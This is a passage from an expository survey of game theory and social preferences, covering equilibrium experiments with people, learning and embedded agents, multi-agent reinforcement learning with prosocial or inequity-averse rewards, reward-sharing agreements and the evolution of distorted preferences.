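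This is a large improvement, but people who tossed a coin would have chosen the equilibrium strategy half the time. One reason people didn't choose it more often may be that they couldn't rely on their opponents to act on their own preferences. Everyone could see their own ranking, but in games where one of their two strategies was dominated (worse for them whatever the opponent did), they still chose it about a quarter of the time.

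The game below, which accounts for 55 of the 147 decisions, shows why that matters.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 4 | 8, 3 |
| **Down** | 3, 3 | 7, 7 |

A selfish row player should go up. A selfish column player who is sure of this should go left, for €4 instead of €3. But if the row player goes down with probability p, the column player earns an average of 4 − p euros by going left and 3 + 4p euros by going right, so right is better whenever p is above 1/5. If a quarter of row players go down, their dominated strategy, a column player can sensibly depart from the equilibrium and go right.

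The dominated choices also raise doubts about the rankings, because people may have misreported what they wanted or failed to act on it. Brunner and colleagues found no sign that people lied to mislead their opponents, since dominated choices were about equally common whether or not opponents saw the rankings. When they excluded everyone who had made a dominated choice, seeing opponents' rankings had a larger effect, with equilibrium play at about 24 per cent without the rankings and 55 per cent with them.

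The published version (2021) also reports a significant effect of the information. It adds that people were more likely to choose a strategy that could lead to their favourite outcome, or one that ruled out their least favourite, than to choose an equilibrium strategy. In a related experiment, *Nash equilibrium play in preference games*, Rau found that predictions based on people's rankings matched significantly more of their choices than predictions based on money.

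People are also poor at guessing each other's preferences. In an experiment by Paul Healy that Brunner and colleagues describe, both players correctly predicted each other's ranking in only 64 per cent of games. Healy (2024), a later draft of that work, finds that correct guesses can explain some surprising behaviour. In the centipede game, where players take turns to pass or stop, selfish players pass early on because they correctly believe that altruistic opponents will pass back. But better information about preferences wouldn't explain why many cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma knowingly choose an outcome they like less.

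A Bayesian Nash equilibrium can't explain them either, because none of its types chooses a dominated strategy. Brunner and colleagues therefore add a "noisy" type that chooses at random. The resulting model is consistent with the choices people made without the information, but it makes only loose predictions, partly because the rankings don't show how strong anyone's preferences are.

### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

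Players in a Bayesian game agree on how common each type is, but in the 1990s the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who may not agree on anything. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reviews their results. In their subjective equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to her own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what she will observe while she follows it. Her beliefs about what other strategies would lead to can be wrong, because she never tests them.

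Suppose two altruists, who each count their own dollars plus half of the other's, repeatedly play the game in the money table without having seen the table. Each wrongly believes that if she cooperates, nobody will get any money. Both defect every time and get $4 each, which gives each a payoff of 6. Nothing they see contradicts their beliefs, so this is a subjective equilibrium. It can't be a Nash equilibrium, even of the repeated game, because either of them would get a payoff of at least 7 per round by cooperating, whatever the other did. An observer might take them for selfish players in a prisoner's dilemma, although they are altruists pursuing their goals rationally.

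This can't happen if the players can see everyone's moves and know how their own payoffs depend on them. Kalai and Lehrer proved that in such a repeated game, every subjective equilibrium produces the same course of play as some Nash equilibrium. They also proved that players will eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, always choose a best response, and start with beliefs that contain a "grain of truth", which roughly means that they don't rule out anything that could really happen.

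The players don't need to know each other's payoffs for this result, because a player who can predict what her partner will do doesn't need to know why. However, a repeated game usually has many Nash equilibria, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the players will reach. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, patient players could end up in permanent defection or in cooperation sustained by the threat of retaliation.

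The grain-of-truth condition is also demanding. Each player is trying to predict others who are also learning, so her initial beliefs must allow for strategies as complicated as her own. John Nachbar showed that players sometimes cannot both hold such beliefs and respond optimally after every possible history. Thomas Norman later showed that in many games it is enough for them to predict and respond well in the play that actually occurs.

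When players see less, learning can lead them to an outcome that no Nash equilibrium produces. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) constructs a three-player game in which the first two players settle into safe choices and never learn what taking a risk would have revealed. The third player gets 0, although every Nash equilibrium would give her 1. This outcome remains a steady state however patient the players are, which disproves an earlier conjecture that sufficiently patient players in such games would experiment enough to reach a Nash equilibrium.

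Players may also use models that are too simple to be accurate. Hamed, Marden and Shamma (2026) study this case in *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling*. Each agent chooses the best strategy for its own simplified model, which must match the long-run frequencies of the signals the agent receives. A trader, for example, might model prices as random even though they partly depend on her own trades. Hamed and colleagues prove that a standard learning method reaches such an equilibrium if the agents' actions affect the environment weakly enough and if there is an equilibrium in which each agent's best action is strictly better than its alternatives.

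### Learning one's own payoffs while playing

A player may have to discover her own payoffs too. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) analyses two players who choose between a safe option and a risky one that they know little about. Each sees what the other chooses but not how it turns out. In a simple equilibrium, each experiments for as long as she would have alone, and their choices reveal what they have found only after that. The players can also agree to reveal their results only after extra rounds of experimenting, so that the prospect of learning the other's results gives each a reason to continue.

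Kang (2026) extends Kalai and Lehrer's approach to this situation in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*. All players see each other's actions, but each sees only her own payoffs, which include random noise. Each player keeps a finite list of strategies her opponents might be using and another of what her average payoffs might be. At each step she randomly draws one hypothesis from each list, according to the probabilities she currently gives them, and plays what would be the best response if both were true.

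Choosing a hypothesis at random leads to mistakes at first, but these matter less as evidence accumulates. Kang proves that play eventually stays close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game, where payoffs are the players' true averages. The proof assumes that both lists contain the truth, that experience eventually rules out every wrong hypothesis that would affect a player's decisions, and that players carry out the plans they select. It also excludes some games with strongly opposed interests. Players don't need to learn each other's payoffs, or even any of their own that would never affect their choices.

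Kang tested the method on a small language model, Qwen 3.5-27B, which played five repeated games against a copy of itself. The prompt described a cooperative strategy and told the model to expect its opponent to follow it. With known payoffs, the model followed the cooperative path in at least 99.5 per cent of the last 11 guaranteed rounds in every game. When it had to learn the payoffs from noisy observations, it did so in 73 to 79 per cent. With simpler prompts, which asked for the next action directly or after a prediction of the opponent's next move, it never did so in more than 15 per cent.

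These results show that the model can carry out a cooperative plan while it is still learning its goals in the game, but not that it would find such a plan without being told about it. On a more lenient measure that counted any equilibrium action, including mutual defection, all three methods scored 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, with or without known payoffs.

### When a player's choice is evidence about her partner

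All of these concepts assume that when a player considers changing her strategy, she can hold the others' strategies fixed. Suppose two copies of the same program play the money table, and each wants only its own dollars. By the standard reasoning, both should defect. But if they run the same code on the same information and make no random choices, they will do the same thing, so they will get either $7 each or $4 each, and neither will get $8.

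Meulemans and colleagues develop equilibrium concepts for agents that take this into account. Their "embedded" agents predict their own actions as well as everything else, and treat each choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. This is evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action would bring about, and so should defect against a twin.

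In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is best by this evidential standard, given its own beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. The agents needn't know from the start that they are similar. Suppose the two copies play repeatedly but consider only the current round's dollars. Cooperating earns an agent $3 more than defecting if the other player is a copy, and $1 less if not. So an agent cooperates once it thinks the other player has more than a 1/4 chance of being a copy.

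Let the agent start with a probability of 0.1 that its partner is a copy. Suppose it also thinks that an unrelated program would have a 1/2 chance of defecting in the first round, and a 1/4 chance of defecting in both of the first two. At first both copies defect. A copy was certain to make the same move and an unrelated program was not, so the probability of a copy rises to

0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 1/2) ≈ 0.18,

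and after a second joint defection to

0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 1/4) ≈ 0.31.

Both copies cooperate from the third round on. But if each thought that at least a third of unrelated programs would go on defecting forever, the probability would never get above 1/4, and they would never cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues derive a similar threshold for their own version of the game.

In repeated games, embedded agents provably come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium eventually, as long as their beliefs contain a grain of truth and give some probability to each of their own possible actions. Agents with very broad beliefs can meet the grain-of-truth condition. One example is an idealised agent that considers every computable universe and favours simple ones. This agent tends to expect partners similar to itself, because a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one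 with two different programs.

However, two unrelated programs could also cooperate forever because each mistakes the other for a copy. Neither would defect, so neither would learn that the other would have kept cooperating. Their observations would be consistent with their beliefs, even though each could have taken the extra dollar by defecting.

People may also treat their own choice as a sign of what others will do. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2012) argue in *Evidential equilibria in static games* that such reasoning explains behaviour in many experiments, including prisoner's dilemmas, and they propose an "evidential equilibrium" based on it. If they are right, some people who cooperate in the money table may still be selfish.

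### Preferences as a probability distribution

Free-energy equilibria represent an agent's goals as a probability distribution over trajectories (whole courses of events), in which better trajectories have higher probabilities. They come from active inference, a theory of biological agents that models action as an attempt to bring what an agent expects closer to what it prefers. The workshop paper *Free-Energy Equilibria* introduced the concept, and Hyland (2026) develops it in the thesis *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*.

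If U(h) is the agent's utility for a trajectory h, its preference distribution is

exp(βU(h))/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β measures how strongly the agent pursues its goal relative to its habits. For a selfish player of the money table with β = 1, this distribution gives a probability of about 0.72 to defecting alone, 0.26 to mutual cooperation, 0.013 to mutual defection and 0.005 to cooperating alone. These numbers aren't predictions. They are another way of writing down what she wants.

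She also has a habitual strategy π⁰, and departing from it is costly. In a game with a single round, she chooses the strategy π that minimises

(distance of π from π⁰) − β × (expected payoff).

In a free-energy equilibrium, every player does this given the others' strategies. The solution is to choose each action a with a probability proportional to

π⁰(a) × exp(β × expected payoff of a).

In the money table, a selfish player always earns $1 more by defecting. With β = 1 and no habit either way, she cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27 per cent. With β = 5, this falls to 0.7 per cent. But with β = 1 and a habit of cooperating nine times out of ten, she cooperates about 77 per cent of the time, even though she doesn't care about her partner.

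The model can therefore account for dominated choices like those in Brunner and colleagues' experiment. It also predicts that, other things being equal, people will make mistakes that lose them a lot of payoff less often than mistakes that lose them little. A type that chooses at random would not show this pattern. But if β and habits can be set freely for each player, the model can fit a wide range of behaviour, so a serious test would have to measure them separately.

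Hyland proves that as β grows without limit, free-energy equilibria in which players act independently approach Nash equilibria. His results assume that the players know the rules and each other's payoffs and strategies, and that their beliefs stay fixed. His framework can describe agents with private or mistaken models of the world, but these results don't cover such agents.

Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the size of a player's payoffs affects her behaviour in this model. Doubling all her payoffs has the same effect as doubling β, so an observer can infer only the product of the two from her choices. A large product means that she readily departs from her habits to get what she wants, not that she gains more from an outcome than her partner does.

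## What happens when learning agents are given social goals of their own?

An experimenter who studies people has to find out what they want. An experimenter who trains several learning agents together can decide what they want, and then see what they do. The usual way to give such an agent a social goal is to set

internal reward = own environment reward + social term,

where the social term depends on how the other agents are doing. The experimenter then scores the group by its environment rewards alone. Otherwise a group could improve its score just by caring more. In the money table, two players who value each other's dollars as much as their own each get an internal reward of 14 from mutual cooperation, but there is still only $14 between them.

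### One prosocial agent in a stag hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, used one of the simplest social rewards:

(1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward.

A selfish agent has α = 0, and an agent with α = 0.5 weights its own and its partner's rewards equally. Peysakhovich and Lerer asked whether a designer who controls only one agent could raise that agent's environment reward by making it value its partner's reward too.

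This can work in a stag hunt. Suppose two players get 2 each if they hunt a stag together, a player who hunts alone gets −2, and a player who forages always gets 1. Hunting together and foraging separately are both equilibria. A selfish player who thinks her partner will hunt with probability p expects 2p − 2(1 − p) from hunting and 1 from foraging, so she hunts only if p is above 3/4. With α = 0.5, she also counts her partner's payoff, including the −2 her partner gets from hunting alone. Hunting is then worth 2p − 0.5(1 − p) and foraging −0.5p + (1 − p), so she hunts if p is above 3/8.

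Two selfish players who start out thinking that p is 1/2 will both forage. A prosocial player who starts with the same belief will hunt, and a selfish partner who keeps seeing her hunt will eventually hunt too. Both then earn 2 instead of 1. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's simulations, one prosocial agent in a pair worked almost as well as two.

The effect of making one agent prosocial depends on how much influence that agent has. When five agents played on a star-shaped network, making the central one prosocial greatly improved the group's chances of hunting. When all five were connected to each other, a single prosocial agent had little effect. In another game, where the lowest effort by any agent determined how well a joint project went, the group coordinated poorly even when every agent was prosocial.

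A prosocial agent is also easy to exploit in a prisoner's dilemma. Against a selfish partner in the money table, an agent with α = 0.5 would, like the altruist, earn $3 for its owner instead of $4.

### Guilt and envy over apples

In a sequential social dilemma, agents have to learn how to cooperate over many steps while the other agents are learning too, whereas cooperating in the money table takes a single choice. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines such dilemmas by sorting policies into cooperative and defecting ones and comparing their average returns. Everyone must do better if all cooperate than if all defect, and a cooperator must do better when the others cooperate than when they defect. Defecting must also bring a higher return than cooperating when few others cooperate, when most others do, or in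 both cases. The money table meets these conditions, since each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets 3 and a lone defector gets 8.

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two games where an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river and stops apples from growing in a field some distance away. Somebody has to leave the field to clean the river, and gets no reward for cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby. The chance of regrowth per step is 5 per cent with at least three apples nearby, 0.5 per cent with only one, and zero with none. Each agent is tempted to eat the last apples before somebody else does. In both games an agent can also fine another, which reduces its own reward by 1 and the other's by 50.

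Ordinary selfish agents did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues gave other agents a version of Fehr and Schmidt's aversion to inequality. Since two agents rarely eat at the same moment, comparing their rewards step by step would say little about who is doing better. Each agent therefore compares running totals in which older rewards count for less:

eⱼ(t) = γλ × eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t).

Here rⱼ(t) is agent j's environment reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a number that the designer chooses. With N agents, agent i's internal reward is

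rᵢ − [a/(N − 1)] × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − [b/(N − 1)] × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0).

The a term is a simple model of envy, and the b term is a simple model of guilt. Hughes and colleagues tested them separately and got their strongest results with a = 5 and b = 0.05.

Even a b of 0.05 can matter, because the penalty applies at every step until the agent's lead fades. If γλ is 0.9, an agent that stays ahead of everyone else loses 0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ⋯) = 0.5 to guilt for each apple it eats, half of what the apple is worth. Envy is much stronger. An agent that stays behind loses 1.25 × 10 = 12.5 for each apple eaten by an agent ahead of it, so fining that agent is well worth the 1 it gives up.

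Guilt worked well in Cleanup. Two of the five agents regularly cleaned the river, since the quickest way for a guilty agent to reduce its lead is to make apples grow for others. Envy didn't help there, because fining others doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent could make the whole group harvest sustainably by fining those who ate too much, though the fines greatly reduced the group's reward.

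When Hughes and colleagues delayed the social term, its benefits disappeared. This supports their explanation that guilt and envy give agents an early warning of damage that would otherwise show up in their rewards much later. They also found that guilty agents were "quite exploitable", and that Cleanup needed a large proportion of them.

Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that this formula treats two agents with equal rewards alike, even if one cleaned the river and the other only ate. They therefore multiply each other agent's reward by an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much that agent affected the present state. Their agents earned 54 per cent more in total than inequity-averse agents in Cleanup, and 39 per cent more in Harvest. However, the multiplier also shrinks everyone else's positive rewards in the comparison,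 which increases guilt and reduces envy, so some of the gain may come from these changes rather than from recognising who contributed.

### Aiming for a share of the reward

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a target for how reward should be divided. They build on Kelley and Thibaut's effective matrix and on a measure from psychology called Social Value Orientation. The actual division is an angle,

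θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward),

and the internal reward is

own reward − w × |target angle − θ|.

An agent with a target of 45° wants everyone to get the same, and one with a target of 90° wants the others to get everything. In the money table, the angle is 45° when both players cooperate or both defect, about 21° for a lone defector, and about 69° for a lone cooperator. Cooperating instead of defecting costs a player $1 and increases the angle by about 24.4°. So if w is above 1/24.4, or about 0.041 per degree, a player with a target of 90° always cooperates, while one with a target of 45° cooperates only if the other player does.

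McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table shows the total environment reward and a measure of equality, which is 1 if all agents get the same reward and 0 if one agent gets all of it.

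| Targets | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In populations with a target of 90°, every agent wanted the others to have the apples, but some agents still had to eat them. Most learned to serve the group, while a few specialised in eating, contrary to their social preference. In mixed populations, the agents with higher targets cleaned more, and they often went to the river before the apples ran out.

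McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, but they didn't train a population in which every target was 75°. The mixed population's success in Cleanup may therefore be due to its average target rather than its variety. At an average of 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, the mixed and uniform populations earned similar totals.

### When agents can't see each other's rewards

These schemes give agents information they might not have outside a simulation. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) studied agents unsure which game they were playing. Two agents have four coins each and can put them into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies by f and splits equally. With f = 1.5 this is a prisoner's dilemma, while with f = 3.5 contributing is best whatever the other agent does. When agents saw only a noisy estimate of f,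 they contributed much less, even in games where contributing was best for them. Cooperation rose again when part of each agent's reward came from imagining how it would do against a copy of itself. If both copies contribute, each gets 4f coins instead of 4, so contributing looks better than keeping the coins whenever f is above 1.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained agents that never see each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then uses the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards from what they observe and do. An agent that has received a reward of 10 for walking through a door predicts that others will also receive 10 for it.

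The agent can add a social term based on these estimates to its reward. Or it can keep its selfish reward and change how it learns, by reinforcing an action more strongly if the others then do well. In that case its social preference is in its learning rule rather than its reward function.

Mohamed and colleagues tested both methods in Cleanup with five agents, in a version of Harvest with seven, and in Escape Room with five. In Escape Room, each agent chooses whether to pull a lever, and loses 1 if it does. If at least three pull it at once, every agent at the door gets 10. The best possible total is therefore 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, with three agents at the lever and two at the door. The table gives averages over eight training runs. "Benevolent" agents value the others' average reward. The benevolent agents that estimate this average use the learning-rule method, while the inequity-averse agents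 have the social term in their reward.

| Agents | Escape Room total | Cleanup total | Cleanup, poorest agent | Harvest total | Harvest, poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolent, see rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolent, estimate rewards | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity-averse, see rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
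| Inequity-averse, estimate rewards | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

In Cleanup, the benevolent agents that saw each other's rewards produced the most apples, but the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning. The inequity-averse agents that estimated rewards produced 12 per cent fewer apples and shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. This near-equal sharing probably comes more from forecasting what each agent will soon earn than from estimating rewards. Without a forecast, an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat. Agents that saw true rewards stopped eating altogether when the penalty for being ahead was strong, so Mohamed and colleagues had to use a weak one.

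Harvest was harder, and the inequity-averse agents that saw rewards fined each other into enormous losses, although the results varied widely between runs. Not every gain in this game comes from caring about others. Agents whose own reward was rescaled, with no information about anyone else, earned a total of 302, and the poorest agent ended up with 31.

When agents could see only the area around them, the forecast led inequity-averse agents to stop cooperating, because they misjudged positions they had never been in. The benevolent agents kept cooperating.

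In another test, two of the five Cleanup agents got a reward of 2 for each apple instead of 1. Those two agents didn't get more apples under any of the schemes, even when the agents could see the true rewards. An agent that estimates others' rewards measures everyone's outcomes on its own scale. It solves the problem of comparing different agents' payoffs by assuming that an apple is worth the same to everyone.

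### Household agents that take turns

*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) considers programs that schedule appliances for their owners. In its simplest example, two households each want to run a 5-kilowatt appliance for ten hours, starting at the same time. Electricity costs $5 per kilowatt-hour when one appliance is running and $10 when both are. Each hour of delay costs a household $30 in inconvenience.

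If both households start at their preferred time, each pays $500. If one waits ten hours, it bears a cost of $250 + $300 = $550 and the other pays $250, so the total cost falls from $1,000 to $800. Neither household wants to wait, but if they took turns, each would bear an average cost of $400 a day.

To encourage this, Perera and colleagues give an agent a bonus of

Ω × (cost of cooperating / agent's total cost),

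where Ω is a large number and the cost of cooperating is how much the agent could have saved by doing what was best for itself. A household that waits on one of two days bears $550 when it could have paid $500, and its total for both days is $800. Its bonus is therefore Ω × 50/800. The agent gets the bonus only if its own costs and everyone else's are below their recent averages. A household that waits every day while its neighbour never does bears $550 a day, more than before, so it gets nothing. The agent can check all this from prices and total demand, without knowing anything about its neighbour's preferences.

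Perera and colleagues simulated populations that gradually switch to strategies with lower costs, in a simplified game where waiting costs 1.5 times as much as running both appliances together. When the households didn't expect to interact for long, populations without the bonus mostly failed to take turns, while populations with it took turns and cut their costs by about 25 per cent. When only one of two populations had the bonus, both still had lower costs than when neither did, but if future interaction was unlikely enough, the population without the bonus reduced its costs more because the other was more likely to start by waiting. The learning experiments involved only two households with one or two appliances each, so we don't know how well the bonus would work in a whole city.

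### Why would an owner want a social agent?

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) object that a self-interested owner may have no good reason to give an agent a social reward. The objection holds for an agent that always cooperates in the money table, and for a guilty agent that cleans the river for selfish companions. It doesn't always hold, because the prosocial hunter and the turn-taking household can earn more for their owners. Still, a designer who shows that a group of social agents does well hasn't yet shown that anyone would choose to own one.

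Willis and colleagues propose that agents agree in advance to exchange some of their environment reward. Each of n agents keeps a proportion s of what it earns and divides the rest equally among the others, so agent i ends up with

s × rᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] × (total reward of the others).

Suppose two selfish players make this agreement before playing the game in the money table. Against a cooperator, a player gets $7 from cooperating and 8s + 3(1 − s) = 3 + 5s dollars from defecting. Against a defector, she gets 3s + 8(1 − s) = 8 − 5s dollars from cooperating and $4 from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good in both cases if s is at most 4/5, so the players need to exchange at least a fifth of their earnings. If they exchange a quarter, cooperating is strictly better. It pays $7 instead of $6.75 against a cooperator, and $4.25 instead of $4 against a defector.

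At the minimum exchange, a player keeps 80 cents of each dollar she earns and gets 20 cents of each dollar her partner earns. This is the same 4-to-1 ratio at which an altruist starts to cooperate. But altruism changes only a player's payoffs, while the agreement changes how the dollars are divided between players who are still selfish. In Weibull's terms, the agreement changes the protocol.

A selfish player can even gain by making such a commitment alone. If the row player promises 30 per cent of her earnings to the column player, the column player does best to cooperate. The row player then defects and keeps $5.60 of her $8, and the column player gets $3 + $2.40 = $5.40. Without the promise, they would have got $4 each.

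Larger groups may have to share more. If each of ten players can give up $1 to bring the others $4 in total, split equally, each can keep at most 4/13 of her earnings, or about 31 per cent. But if each player's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, she can keep 80 per cent, however large the group is, by sending the other 20 per cent to the player whose cooperation she depends on.

The agents need a way to enforce the agreement and a currency they all value equally, and they must want to sign it. In the game of Chicken, a player who expects the other to give way can do better without an agreement, so she has no reason to offer one. The agreement may also fail if the players aren't simply trying to earn money. Suppose a player in the money table's game wants only to maximise her lead over her partner. If they exchange a quarter of their earnings, defecting against a cooperator still puts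 her $2.50 ahead, so she will defect.

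## Which goals survive selection, or would a strategic designer choose?

An owner deciding whether to build a social agent cares about what the agent will bring her, whatever the agent wants. Evolution works in a similar way. Agents act on their own payoffs, and their actions determine everyone's material payoffs, which then determine which kinds of agent multiply or which design an owner keeps. When an altruist meets a selfish partner in the money table, selection acts on the $3 she leaves with, not on the payoff she was maximising.

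Singh and colleagues' search for an optimal reward had the same two levels, but in their work a distorted reward made up for an agent's limits. When several agents interact, a distorted reward can help even an agent that plans perfectly, because the others may respond to the goals they see it has.

### Owners and managers

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied firms whose owners want profit but leave decisions to managers. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and their managers choose outputs q₁ and q₂ at the same time. Each unit sells for 12 − Q more than it costs to make, where Q is the two firms' total output.

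If the first manager wants to maximise profit, he maximises q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), so his best output is (12 − q₂)/2. When both managers do this, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16.

Now suppose the first owner pays her manager so that he values each unit sold by an extra 3, and the second manager knows this. The first manager's best output rises to (15 − q₂)/2. The second manager still wants only profit, but he expects a crowded market and makes less. They end up making 6 units and 3 units, and the first owner earns 18 while the second earns 9. (The bonus itself need not cost the owner anything, because she can lower the manager's fixed salary to match.)

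The second owner can do the same. If her bonus is m, the first owner's best bonus is (12 − m)/4. When both choose strategically, they therefore each set a bonus of 2.4, and each firm earns 11.52.

| Bonus per unit | Outputs | Price above cost | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 4 | 4 | 16, 16 |
| 3 for the first manager, and the second knows | 6, 3 | 3 | 18, 9 |
| 3 for the first manager, and the second doesn't know | 5.5, 4 | 2.5 | 13.75, 10 |
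| 2.4 for both, and both know | 4.8, 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52, 11.52 |

Both owners would be better off if neither paid bonuses, but an owner who gave hers up alone would earn only 10.24. If each owner could choose only between no bonus and a bonus of 2.4, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. In Fershtman and Judd's version, the owners pay their managers for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. Revenue doesn't account for costs, so rewarding it has the same effect as a bonus per unit.

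The best distortion depends on how the firms compete. Suppose their products differ somewhat and the managers set prices instead of outputs. Each firm sells 12 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) units, with prices measured above cost. If the managers maximise profit, they set a price of 4 and each firm earns 32. An owner wants her manager to be less keen to sell, because a higher price encourages the rival to raise its price too. If both owners choose strategically, each charges her manager about 0.55 per unit sold. Prices rise to about 4.36, so customers pay more and each firm earns about 33.3.

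### When nobody can see the goal

The first owner's bonus of 3 raises her profit only because it makes the second manager cut his output from 4 to 3. If he doesn't know about the bonus, he makes 4 units and the first manager makes 5.5, so the first owner earns 13.75 instead of the 16 she would earn without a bonus. More generally, if her choice of bonus can't affect the rival's output, she wants the most profitable reply to that output, and a manager who maximises profit will choose it without a bonus.

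The second manager also has good reason to doubt an announced bonus unless he can check it. Suppose the first owner announces a bonus of 3 but secretly cancels it. If the second manager believes her and makes 3 units, her own manager makes 4.5 units and she earns 20.25, more than the 18 she would earn by keeping the bonus. Fershtman and Judd assume that owners seldom change these contracts and that managers would learn each other's incentives through repeated play.

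The rival must also be free to respond. If the second owner orders her manager to make 4 units whatever happens, the first owner gains nothing from a bonus. Fershtman and Judd reply that an owner who is unsure about demand won't want to give such an order, because her manager will know more than she does when he decides. In the money table, though, a selfish partner defects whatever the agent's visible goals are, so an owner can't win her cooperation in a single round by choosing those goals.

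### Why small distortions survive

Economists have often argued that competition eliminates firms that don't maximise profit, so we can treat the survivors as profit maximisers. The owner who earned 18 is a counterexample. To find out how common such cases are, economists build models in which preferences evolve. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, trace the formal study of this question largely to a 1992 paper by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari. In their method, which became known as the indirect evolutionary approach, selection acts on preferences and affects behaviour only through them. In Güth and Yaari's example, where players knew each other's preferences, a preference for reciprocity was stable.

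The usual test of stability starts with a population of "residents" who all have the same preferences, and adds a few "mutants" with different ones. Everyone plays an equilibrium given their own preferences. The residents' preferences are stable if residents get higher material payoffs than any such mutants.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that undistorted preferences fail in almost every game of a certain kind. We can see why by giving the first manager a very small bonus, m. If his rival doesn't react, the firm earns

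16 − m²/4,

and if his rival does react, it earns

16 + 4m/3 − 2m²/9.

With m = 0.1, the firm loses 0.0025 in the first case and gains about 0.13 in the second. The first manager's output already maximized his firm's profit, and the profit curve is flat at its maximum, so a small change in his own output barely lowers the firm's profit. But the rival did not choose his output to maximize the first firm's profit, so even a small change in the rival's output has a noticeable effect on that profit.

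In general, the effect of a slight distortion on a player's material payoff is

(effect of her own action) × (change in it) + (effect of the other's action) × (change in it).

The first product is 0 when she starts from her best action. Heifetz and colleagues show that the second is almost never 0. If it is negative, a slight distortion in the opposite direction will help, so a player harmed by a little altruism would gain from a little spite. As long as more successful types displace less successful ones, the population can't settle on undistorted payoffs. The same result implies that a player can gain from hiring a delegate with different preferences in almost every such game.

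Heifetz and colleagues also work out an example in which players overestimate the return to their own actions. With the numbers from the market above, selection drives this overconfidence towards 2.4 as the two firms' products become perfect substitutes. This limit equals the bonus the owners chose, even though no one chooses the overconfidence.

The theorem assumes that players observe each other's preferences and can adjust their actions by small amounts. It doesn't apply to the money table, which has only two actions. An altruist who values each dollar her partner gets at 10 cents still defects there, so her slight altruism has no effect. Undistorted preferences can still fail when observation is noisy, as they do in the overconfidence example when players see each other's bias with a limited random error.

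Which distortion spreads depends on the game. Alger and Weibull describe a model by Helmut Bester and Güth in which each player's material payoff is (k − x)x + cxy, where x is her effort and y is her partner's. The stable preferences put a weight of c/2 on the partner's payoff and 1 − c/2 on the player's own. If c is positive, each player's effort makes the other's more productive, and altruism spreads because it encourages partners to work harder. If c is negative, the weight on the partner's payoff is also negative, and spite spreads. Alger and Weibull suggest that people who hunted big game in teams may therefore have evolved more altruism than people who lived by gathering scarce food.

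### Recognising a fellow cooperator

In games with only a few actions, observable preferences help in another way. Suppose a large population of selfish people meets in random pairs to play the game in the money table. A few newcomers join who dislike inequality enough to prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. If everyone can see each other's preferences, the newcomers can defect against selfish people and get $4, and cooperate with each other and get $7. Selfish people always get $4, so the newcomers do better on average and multiply.

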